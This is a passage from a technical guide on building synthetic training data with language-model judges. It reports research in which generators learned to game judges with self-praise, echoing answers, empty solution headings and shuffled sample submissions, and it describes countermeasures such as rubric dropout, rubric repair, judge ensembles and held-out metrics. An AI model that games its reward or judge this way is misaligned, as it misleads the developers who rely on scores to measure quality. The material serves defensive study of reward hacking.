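Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered the model's score on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. A firm that checked only with such a comparison could therefore have preferred the model that was worse at following instructions.

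Wang and colleagues also had a language-model agent search the training logs for the onset, without telling it about the planted bias. The agent could compare answers from different steps and run its own calculations, and on average it came within 20 steps of the reference onset. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. An answer that ends with an offer of further help looks harmless by itself, and the problem is visible only when nearly every high-scoring answer ends that way.

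These onsets can't be used to estimate how long a real training run is safe. A bonus of half the ordinary scale for a single habit is larger than most natural biases, and the ordinary judge has other biases that the generator could exploit in the meantime. A smaller bonus delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it. For certain words in medical answers, gaming began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 and at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

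### Repeated rounds of filtering and retraining

A firm can also optimise its generator against the filter without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly generating answers, filtering them and retraining the generator on those that pass. If each new generator reproduces the proportions in its training set, the firm's earlier figures are enough to calculate the effect.

The filter keeps 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by 4.5. The share of good answers rises from 70% to 91% after one round and 98% after two.

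Retraining also introduces errors, because a generator copies its training data imperfectly. Let δ be the share of good answers that this turns into bad ones in each round. Without a filter, a δ of 10% would reduce the share of good answers from 70% to 24% in ten rounds. With a filter that keeps a share *t* of the good answers and *f* of the bad ones, the share of good answers settles at

$$\pi^* = \frac{(1 - \delta)\,t - f}{t - f}$$

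as long as (1 − δ)*t* is greater than *f*. For the firm's filter this is 87%. If the filter kept 60% of the bad answers, it would still hold the share of good ones at 70%. If it kept more than 81%, the good answers would die out. An imperfect filter can therefore prevent degradation, provided that it removes bad answers faster than retraining creates them.

The calculation hides the main danger because it treats all bad answers alike. Suppose that 2% of the first generator's answers are echoing answers that always get a 5, and 28% are bad in ways the judge usually detects. The firm can set its threshold at 4, which keeps 90% of the good answers and 20% of the ordinary bad ones, or at 5, which keeps 50% of the good answers and 3% of the ordinary bad ones. Ignoring δ, the output changes as follows.

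| Rounds | Good (threshold 4) | Echoing (threshold 4) | Good (threshold 5) | Echoing (threshold 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 2% | 70% | 2% |
| 1 | 89% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 3% | 97% |

The stricter filter, with a threshold of 5, produces a better dataset after one round but ruins the generator within ten. It is twice as likely to keep an echoing answer as a good one, compared with 1.1 times as likely at threshold 4, and the ratio of echoing to good answers grows by that factor each round. The average score still rises because echoing answers get full marks.

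The range of good answers narrows in the same way. If explanations of rare faults make up 10% of the good answers and pass the filter 80% of the time, while the other good answers pass 90% of the time, their share falls to about 3% after ten rounds, even though nothing is wrong with them.

Even a perfect filter narrows the data. Suppose that quality is normally distributed, the filter keeps the best half each round, and each new generator reproduces the average and spread of the data it was trained on. The first round raises average quality by 0.8 standard deviations but shrinks the spread to 60% of its original value, so the next round has less variation to select from. After five rounds the spread is 8% of the original, and the total gain can never exceed about 2 original standard deviations.

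Adding fresh human answers in every round counteracts the growth of a hidden fault. If they make up a share λ of each training set and contain no echoing answers, then once the ordinary bad answers are nearly gone, the share of echoing answers shrinks whenever

$$(1 - \lambda) \times \frac{\text{share of echoing answers kept}}{\text{share of good answers kept}} < 1$$

Anything above 10% human answers is enough at threshold 4, but at the stricter threshold of 5 the firm would have to use more than half, which is far more of the text that synthetic data was meant to replace.

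## Making the filter harder to exploit

Fresh human answers dilute the echoing answers, but the judge still gives the echoing ones a 5. The firm can also change the judge, its rubric or how training uses the score. Most of these methods close one gap in the filter, and a generator under strong optimisation pressure may then find another.

### Training the judge on counterexamples

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the model's response and a reference answer, and replied yes or no to whether the response matched the reference. Early in the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. On 5,000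 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were the same short heading, with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested eleven judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses without content. Four were a blank or a single punctuation mark. The other six were headings or phrases that announce a solution, three of them not in English. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these ten responses, and how often the same judges agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers.

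| Judge | False accepts, average | False accepts, worst case | Agreement with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 96% |
| Same, with 20,000 counterexamples added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 96% |

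Qwen2.5 72B agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of ordinary answers but accepted two thirds of the empty ones. A developer who checked only agreement on ordinary answers would have considered it an excellent judge.

To make the counterexamples, Zhao and colleagues drew 20,000 questions from the 160,000 and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it "no". Nobody had to read the sentences to label them, but a first sentence that contained the answer would get the wrong label. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

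An earlier judge was trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, so comparing the last two rows of the table shows the effect of the counterexamples alone. The counterexamples removed most of the remaining false accepts without reducing agreement on ordinary answers. But the larger drop, from 12.6% to 1.1%, was between the untrained judge and the one trained only on ordinary examples. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, which also differed between those two judges. A firm that prompts a ready-made model might therefore gain most from training it on ordinary labelled answers, though using either kind of example requires a model that the firm can train.

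Letting the judge reason before it decides, and taking a majority vote over five such decisions, requires no training but didn't reliably reduce false accepts. The average false-accept rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 76.9% to 41.5% for Llama 3 8B, but it rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B's false-accept rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Using a larger judge doesn't reliably help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7 and 14 billion parameter models accepted fewer empty responses than the 32 and 72 billion parameter models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. The advantage that Mahmoud and colleagues found for a strong judge may therefore not generalize, since they compared only two training judges.

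To discourage a trick, the judge must accept it less often than the generator solves the questions honestly. If the generator solves 40% of the questions, a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time succeeds more often than honest attempts, while one accepted 3% of the time succeeds less often. The 3% trick still succeeds more often than honest attempts on hard questions that the generator solves only 1% of the time, so those questions remain exploitable after easier ones are safe.

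None of the ten responses appeared in the counterexamples, so the judge's resistance extends at least a little beyond its training. But they closely resembled the counterexamples, and resisting them doesn't prove that the judge would resist new patterns. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the three English responses and tried six of them on GPT-4o, which accepted one of the six on half of the arithmetic questions. They don't report running this test on the retrained judge. The paper's first version also doesn't identify a reinforcement-learning run that used the new judge, which would be a harder test than any fixed list. Resistance to empty answers also may not help the judge catch a fluent answer with a wrong temperature, which is a different fault.

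The firm can produce its own counterexamples by restating questions as answers and reusing the damaged answers from its paired tests. It should leave one kind of fault out of training and test the judge on it. For example, if training on echoing and generic answers also leads the judge to reject more answers with a wrong step, the firm has some evidence that the judge may catch faults the firm hasn't thought of.

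### Changing the criteria at every step

A rubric that never changes is a fixed target. Criteria such as "well organised" recur across thousands of questions, so one template can satisfy them everywhere. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random part of the rubric at each step of reinforcement learning:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

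As in the reward that Mahmoud and colleagues used, *w*ₖ is a criterion's weight and *s*ₖ is the training judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The mask *m*ₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The developer chooses the fraction *f* of criteria to drop, but at least three always remain.

The training algorithm has the generator write sixteen answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each answer had its own mask, an answer could score higher just because it was graded on easier criteria. All sixteen therefore share a mask, and the program draws a new one at the next step. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no judge calls.

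On average, dropping criteria only scales down an answer's lead over its group, but it makes a lead that rests on one criterion noisier than an equal lead spread over several. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The generator thus gets a less steady reward for exploiting one criterion than for producing a broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues call this a motivating intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

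They tracked each run with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, served as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both graded the same answers to test questions not used in training. A constant bias in the reference judge would make its scores too high or too low throughout, but couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. A bias that grows as the answers change could, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly gave credit for.

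In the medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The next table gives average reference scores late in training (steps 400 to 600) for Qwen3 generators of three sizes.

| Subject and generator | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
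| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping half of the criteria did not help the smallest medical generator. With the largest, dropping 60% led to a score of 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every setting once. They repeated only one setting from the table, medicine with 4 billion parameters and half of the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminated the gain. The medical results are therefore weak evidence. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

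Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The three large science runs all peaked near step 200. By step 600, the reference score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. The peak scores were close, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50% dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have given a score ten points above the late average with dropout.

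Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an even chance of dropping out, all three disappear in only one step out of eight. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar embeddings and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears in half of the steps. Across the six combinations of subject and size, block dropout raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout (25.1 against 26.2).

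The firm would have to adapt the method. Its rubric has five criteria, compared with nearly 30 on average in these experiments, so it could drop two at most. It also shouldn't drop the criterion that answers be supported by the manual, since an answer with an invented temperature would then go unpunished at some steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria but haven't tested this.

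### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that checks for missing and vague criteria before training starts. One language model attacks the rubric and then repairs it, for up to seven rounds.

The attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the task, and it states what is wrong with the answer. A separate judge checks that the answer gets full marks. Another model call, without access to the rubric or the marks, decides whether the stated defect is real and serious. If it is, the model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

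In the pump example, the attacker might write an answer that names the strainer and the cutout but tells the technician to press reset while the motor is still hot. This answer would get full marks under a criterion that requires only "a cause and an action". The repaired criterion would also require the answer to tell the technician to let the motor cool first.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. Repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics' score was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them. Concrete answers thus seem to matter, probably because a judge can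 verify a defect in them. Repair made the rubrics only slightly longer, raising the average number of criteria from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark with the main model.

They also trained three generators on 2,000 questions from real chats, using each method's rubrics as the reward. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. As they acknowledge, this is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track whether a reference score fell during training. The judge for the final benchmarks, GPT-4.1, also comes from the same family as the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may share biases. A test on difficult HealthBench questions provides somewhat better evidence because doctors wrote the criteria, although GPT-4.1 again applied them. One generator averaged 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training on directly written rubrics and 32.2 after training on repaired ones.

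RubricArmor makes many model calls for each rubric, so the total is large when every question has its own. The firm uses one rubric for all of its pairs and would need to run the process only once. The larger weakness is that a single model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise will survive every round. Because the firm has only one rubric to repair, a technician could replace the model as quality judge.

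### Correcting for length

Response length can change which method scores higher. In one comparison in *Rubric Armor*, a generator trained with a competing method, ChasingTail, had a 40.0% win rate on AlpacaEval, and one trained with RubricArmor had 39.6%. After a statistical correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%.

For a judge that gives scores, the simplest correction fits a straight line to the scores and subtracts the part that length predicts:

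$$S' = S - b\,(L - \bar{L}), \qquad b = \frac{\sum (L - \bar{L})(S - \bar{S})}{\sum (L - \bar{L})^2}$$

*S* is the score, *L* is the length in words, and the bars mark averages. The first two columns below give the lengths and scores of four invented answers, which average 125 words and 3.5 points. The top of the fraction is 75 + 0 + 0 + 75 = 150, and the bottom is 12,500, so *b* is 0.012, or 1.2 points per 100 words.

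| Length | Judge's score | Corrected, *b* = 0.012 | Corrected, *b* = 0.004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 150 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

With *b* at 0.012, the 100-word answer moves into first place. But the 200-word answer may deserve its score because it includes a step that the others left out, and the regression doesn't distinguish such a step from padding. The firm can measure the judge's actual bias with the paired tests, by padding answers without adding facts. If 100 words of padding raise the score by 0.4 points on average, the right value of *b* is 0.004, and the longest answer stays first.

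For a judge that compares answers, the same idea applies to the logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose a generator's answers are 100 words longer than its opponent's and win 60% of comparisons, and that 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting 0.5 leaves −0.09, so at equal length the generator would win only about 48%.

The calculation takes seconds and uses scores the firm already has. But it removes only the bias the firm has measured, and a generator trained on the corrected score can learn to raise it through layout or tone instead. The line may also stop fitting once the generator writes answers far longer than those used to estimate *b*. If *b* is too large, the correction rewards answers for being too short. The correction is therefore more useful for comparing finished datasets or generators than for protecting a reward.

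### Combining judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors that are peculiar to one of them. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *m* judges has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m} \right)$$

In the earlier example, a judge had an error variance of 4, and quality made up one fifth of a high score. Averaging the scores of four such judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1 and raises quality's share to half. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 2.5, and quality's share is 29%. Adding more of these correlated judges can't raise the share above a third, because averaging doesn't remove the error they have in common.

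The false accepts that Zhao and colleagues measured suggest that judges can share many mistakes. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 72B accepted one of the empty phrases in 90.8% of cases, Llama 3 70B in 86.6% and Llama 3 8B in 85.5%. Regardless of how their mistakes overlap, a majority vote of these judges would accept the phrase at least 81% of the time, and requiring all three to accept it would still let it through at least 63% of the time.

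Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the same phrase in 6.4% of cases. Adding this model to a panel that must accept unanimously would cap the false accepts at that rate, since the panel accepts only what every judge accepts. With an average or a majority vote, the other judges could override it. Requiring unanimity also causes more false rejects, as does requiring every criterion of a rubric to be met.

An ensemble is therefore worth running when its judges fail in different ways, for instance because one of them is given the manual page or comes from another model family. Five samples from the same judge share nearly all of its weaknesses, which may explain why reasoning and voting improved some judges so little. Training also pushes the generator toward answers that the whole panel accepts. *Rubric Dropout* cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles of reward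 models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The firm can run the second judge only on pairs that the first one accepts. This takes 6,900 extra calls instead of 10,000 and gives the same result under a unanimous rule.

### Checks that a program can run

A judge may take a confident "95 °C" for a fact. A program that looks for the number on the manual page won't, whatever the tone of the answer. Some parts of the firm's rubric can become checks of this kind:

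- Every temperature, pressure and time in the answer occurs on the page.
- Every part name occurs in the parts list.
- A repair procedure mentions switching off the power.

These checks need no model calls and give the same result each time, but they make mistakes. They reject a correct conversion of 85 °C to 185 °F and accept a figure that the page gives for a different part. The firm should send the judge any failed answer that contains a unit conversion, and keep asking it whether each figure describes what the answer says it describes.

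A program can test far more when the text is code. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains models to solve machine-learning problems, which requires thousands of practice tasks. Its pipeline converts public datasets and competitions into packages with a description, training data, hidden test answers and a scoring program. The task filter first checks for the essential files and runs the scoring program on a sample submission. It rejects any package that fails, however a judge might rate it.

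A judge reads the description, the preparation code and some of the data only after the first stage. It rates whether the task is valid, the data are sufficient, the task makes real use of the source files, the difficulty is suitable and the data are clean, then gives an overall verdict of recommended, conditional or not recommended. The pipeline keeps only the 5,758 recommended tasks. Because the judge comes second, a good description can't make up for a scoring program that crashes. The judge still has to catch tasks that run perfectly but that a trivial rule could solve, because the first stage can't detect them.

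The project also selects its training examples by running code. Language models write several solutions to each task, and the pipeline runs them, removes those with identical scores and keeps at most the best four. The score depends on how well the predictions match hidden answers, so comments and layout don't affect it.

Reinforcement learning on this score still led to gaming. On difficult tasks, some models, especially the smaller ones, randomly shuffled the sample submission and handed it in as their own. The reward then stuck at a very low level. The scoring program correctly gave these submissions poor scores, but a poor score was easier to get than a good one and earned a higher reward than failing. The project responded by having another model, o3-mini, read the code before running it. Code that o3-mini considers a trick doesn't run and gets a reward of −0.5. This brings back a judge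 that the generator might learn to fool, and the project's description of the check gives no error rate.

### A metric outside the loop

All of these methods change the score that the generator is optimized to raise. To find out whether they work, the firm needs at least one metric that it doesn't use to choose texts, edit prompts, set thresholds or compute rewards. This metric should be a different kind of measure from the training score. A stronger judge with the same rubric can reveal false credits, as the exploitation rate does, but it can't reveal that the rubric is missing a criterion. Technicians who grade answers while consulting the manual can reveal both problems.

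The firm should set aside new questions from manuals that the generator has never used. The 200 pairs that the technicians have already labelled are unsuitable because the firm used them to set its threshold.

A held-out metric is just as useful when a person does the optimising. Suppose ten rounds of prompt editing raise the filter's pass rate from 69% to 85%, but technicians find the same share of good answers in random samples from before and after. The edits have then helped answers pass the filter without making them better, and the firm should go back to the earlier prompt.

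In reinforcement learning, the firm saves the generator at regular intervals and checks each version against the held-out metric. A single drop may be noise, so a sensible rule is to stop training after three checks in a row fall below the best one, and keep the best version. Between checks, the firm can use the self-internalisation gap as a signal, since it takes little compute to measure.

The number of test questions determines how small a decline the firm can detect. If technicians mark 200 answers as good or bad and 60% are good, the standard error is about 3.5 points. That set would easily reveal a fall of 20 points, like the one in the science runs of *Rubric Dropout*, but could miss a fall of 3 points, about the size of the one in the medical runs. Using the same questions at every check helps, because differences in question difficulty then don't affect the comparison.

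Choosing the version with the highest score is a mild form of selection, so that score tends to be too high. If thirty versions are equally good and each measurement has a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will exceed the true value by about one point on average. The firm can use the metric to decide when to stop, but it needs different questions to measure how good the chosen version is.

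### An order for the firm

The table starts with what costs least. The costs assume the firm's 10,000 pairs and its single rubric.

| Order | Measure | Main cost | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Put held-out questions aside | None until someone marks the answers | Always, before any tuning |
| 2 | Correct for length | One regression and some padded answers | When comparing generators or datasets |
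| 3 | Check figures and part names by program | Some programming | Always |
| 4 | Drop criteria at random | No extra calls | Only in reinforcement learning with a long rubric |
| 5 | Attack and repair the rubric | Up to seven rounds of calls | Before the rubric goes into use |
| 6 | Add a judge from another family | Up to 6,900 calls | When the first judge fails paired tests |
| 7 | Train the judge on counterexamples | Thousands of examples and a training run | When many texts or rewards depend on the judge |
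| 8 | Check held-out answers during training | Expert time or a costly judge at every check | Whenever the generator trains on the score |

Changing the judge or its rubric also changes the shares of good and bad pairs that a given threshold keeps, so the firm should rescore its 200 labelled pairs after steps 5, 6 and 7 and reset the threshold if necessary.

A firm that filters its data once can reasonably stop after step 5 if the judge does well on the paired tests. A firm that trains its generator on the score shouldn't skip step 8 to save money, because stopping the science run at its peak would have preserved far more quality than dropout did.

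## Accepting a whole dataset or a trained model

Suppose the firm's filter keeps 6,900 pairs and every answer agrees with its manual page. Two of the pairs ask at what temperature the coolant pump cuts out, but one answer gives 85 °C and the other 95 °C because the manuals cover different product models. A judge that checks each pair against its own page accepts both, and the student can't learn which figure applies. The conflict appears only when a program groups similar questions and compares their answers. The firm can fix it by having the generator name the product model in every question.

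Other faults depend on proportions. One answer that ends with advice to call a technician does no harm, but a student model trained on 6,000 such answers will probably add that advice to every answer. The dataset may also cover topics unevenly, with 3,000 pairs about pumps and none about wiring.

### Finding near-duplicates

A hash function turns a text into a number. Identical texts get the same number, so a program can find exact copies in one pass through the data, but changing a single comma changes the number. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates from a collection of user prompts by hashing only the first and last 200 characters of each. This catches long texts that differ only in the middle, but it also treats different texts as duplicates if they share a fixed opening and closing. For answers as short as those about the pump, it finds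 only exact copies.

To find near-copies, a program can compare the sets of n-grams, *A* and *B*, that two texts contain. Their Jaccard similarity is the share of n-grams that they have in common:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Checking every pair of the 6,900 answers this way would take about 24 million comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. The program hashes every n-gram in a text and keeps only the smallest hash. Each distinct n-gram in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest hash overall. The two texts' minimums match if that n-gram occurs in both, so they match with probability *J*. The program repeats this with 100 hash functions, splits the 100 minimums into 20 groups of five, and compares two texts only if they agree on a whole group. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for texts with a similarity of 0.8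 and about 5% for those with 0.3.

MinHash and other n-gram measures miss paraphrases, and embeddings don't reliably separate paraphrases from texts that merely share a subject. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* when they needed pairs of web documents that were related but not copies. They kept pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.75. Among these, the more similar pairs were more often relevant to each other but also more often duplicates, so the team discarded any pair that shared a run of 13 tokens.

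The firm needs to do the opposite, deleting paraphrases while keeping different answers on the same subject. It could use embeddings to find candidate pairs, then have a judge check whether both answers contain the same facts.

### Scoring the diversity of a set

Deleting duplicates doesn't show how varied the remaining texts are. Several scores try to measure that.

| Score | How a program computes it | Direction |
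| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-*n* | Distinct n-grams in the whole set, divided by all n-grams | Higher is more diverse |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap of each text's n-grams with those of the other texts, averaged over the set | Lower is more diverse |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different texts, from the similarities between all pairs | Higher is more diverse |
| LLM cluster score | A language model sorts small samples into groups | Higher is more diverse |

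The Vendi score starts from a table *K* of similarities, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

When all *n* texts are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. When all are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0 and the score is 1.

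Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, introduced the cluster score. A language model first reads small random samples and proposes criteria for grouping the texts. It then sorts ten random texts at a time into groups, and a further prompt removes groups that make no sense. After *N* such rounds the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{C_i}{S_i}$$

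where *C*ᵢ is the number of groups in round *i* and *S*ᵢ the number of texts per group.

Here is a toy set of five answers:

1. "Clean the strainer and press reset."
2. "Clean the strainer and press reset."
3. "Clean the strainer, then press reset."
4. "Replace the worn shaft seal."
5. "Tighten the loose fuse holder."

The five answers describe three repairs. They contain 23 pairs of neighbouring words, 15 of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.65. A simple Self-BLEU that counts only word pairs measures the share of each answer's pairs that occur in the other answers. That share is 1 for answers 1 and 2, 3/5 for answer 3 and 0 for the last two, so the average is 0.52. If an embedding model treats the first three answers as identical and the others as unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the Vendi score is 2.6. If a judge finds three groups, they contain 5/3 answers on average,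 and the cluster score is 3 / (5/3) = 1.8.

If answer 2 becomes "Remove dirt from the intake filter, then restart" and answer 3 becomes "Unblock the suction screen before switching back on," the set still describes three repairs. The Vendi score for the paraphrases assumes a similarity of 0.8 between the three versions of the first repair. The third column of figures is for five strings of random words.

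| Score | Original set | With paraphrases | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-duplicate pairs (Jaccard of at least 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| LLM cluster score | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Paraphrasing alone is enough to get perfect distinct-2 and Self-BLEU scores. It raises the Vendi score less, by an amount that depends on the embedding model. It leaves the cluster score unchanged if the judge groups answers only by repair, but raises it if the judge also considers wording or tone. Random words get the best possible score on every measure, so a developer could improve all the scores by making the generator choose tokens more randomly, though this would also produce more errors. The firm should therefore measure diversity only on pairs that have passed the quality filter.

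The first row also depends on whether the program compares single words or word pairs. Answers 1 and 3 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.71 for single words but 0.43 for word pairs, so the program identifies them as near-duplicates only when it compares single words.

Distinct-*n* usually falls as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so two sets' scores are comparable only if the sets are the same size. Human text of the same kind is a useful reference.

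To test whether their cluster score predicts training results, Chen and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on real text mixed with various synthetic sets. Benchmark accuracy rose with the score, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning. They also found that writing too many texts about each topic could hurt performance. However, the synthetic sets came from different generators and prompts, so the correlation between score and accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. For example, data from GPT-4o scored as more diverse than data from GPT-3.5 and trained better models, but GPT-4o probably also writes better texts.

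The cluster score also misses duplicates in a large set. Suppose a set of a million texts contains only 10,000 different ones, each appearing 100 times. A random sample of ten would include two copies of the same text only about 0.4% of the time, so the score would be almost the same as for the 10,000 texts alone. The score measures the spread of subjects and styles, so the firm needs to count duplicates separately.

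Newer tests give the developer something specific to fix in the prompt, though they don't give a single figure for diversity. Examples include the part-of-speech compression that Tripto and colleagues used and Niklaus and colleagues' count of identical openings.

### Trying a generator on a small batch

Most of these faults are cheaper to find before the generator has written the whole dataset. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, the method for which Yang and colleagues needed their document pairs, includes such a test. They train a model on the pairs so that it learns to write the second document from the first, then have it write billions of tokens of new text from real web documents. Before each large run, they generate a small batch and have a judge measure three properties:

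- pair-relevance: the new document is about the same topic, event, person or thing as its source
- pair-novelty: it isn't almost identical to its source
- non-repetition: no sentence or pattern occurs more than three times

Yang and colleagues aim for the highest relevance while monitoring the other two. They report failure rates for the generators in their two main experiments, which started from 10 and 50 billion tokens of web text. The judge assessed 1,000 documents from each generator for these three properties and 10,000 for factual errors. A program measured the duplicate rate by comparing a million documents.

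| Failure | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | Real text | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant to its source | 25.6% | 7.8% | – | The generator ignores its input |
| Copy of its source | 0.1% | 0.9% | – | The text adds nothing new |
| Repetitive | 4.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | The generator gets stuck in loops |
| Duplicate of another text | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% | The outputs lack variety |
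| Factual error | 15.1% | 8.7% | 1.8% | The generator invents details |

(The paper's text defines the duplicate rate as the share of unique documents, but it treats lower values as better, so the figures must be the share of duplicates.)

The copying rates are low partly because the judge's prompt counts two texts as copies only if they are the same apart from details such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. A light paraphrase therefore counts as new. Both generators' repetition rates are more than twice that of real text, and with samples of 1,000 the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the generated text matches real text on this measure. A program can delete repetitive documents afterwards, but Yang and colleagues still track the rate because it indicates how good the generator is.

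A batch of 1,000 would be too small for measuring duplicates. Suppose a generator can produce ten million different documents, all equally likely. About 0.01% of the documents in a sample of 1,000 would have a copy in that sample, compared with nearly 10% in a sample of a million.

The generator trained on less text does poorly on these measures, with a quarter of its output irrelevant and 15% factually wrong, but its documents still helped. A model trained on 200 billion tokens, consisting of 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times, averaged 47.7% on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 75 billion of the repeated tokens with synthetic ones raised the average by 2.3 points. Using 200 billion different real tokens would have raised it by 5.5 points. The synthetic text didn't need to be very good to help, because it replaced repeats of documents the model had already seen many times,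 so a firm with plenty of fresh text should require higher quality.

Passing the batch test also doesn't show how much synthetic data to generate. In the same experiment, scores on most of these benchmarks peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens and were lower at 100 billion. In the larger experiment, 125 billion tokens gave better results than 250 billion on nearly every measure.

A batch of 200 pairs costs the firm a few dollars. If 20 of them are irrelevant, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's rate of irrelevant pairs is 7% to 15%. The firm should decide on the highest acceptable rate before it reads the batch, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the generator produces.

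### Auditing the finished dataset

After filtering and removing duplicates, technicians can read a random sample of what remains. If a share *p* of the texts has a defect, a sample of *n* contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 texts,

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

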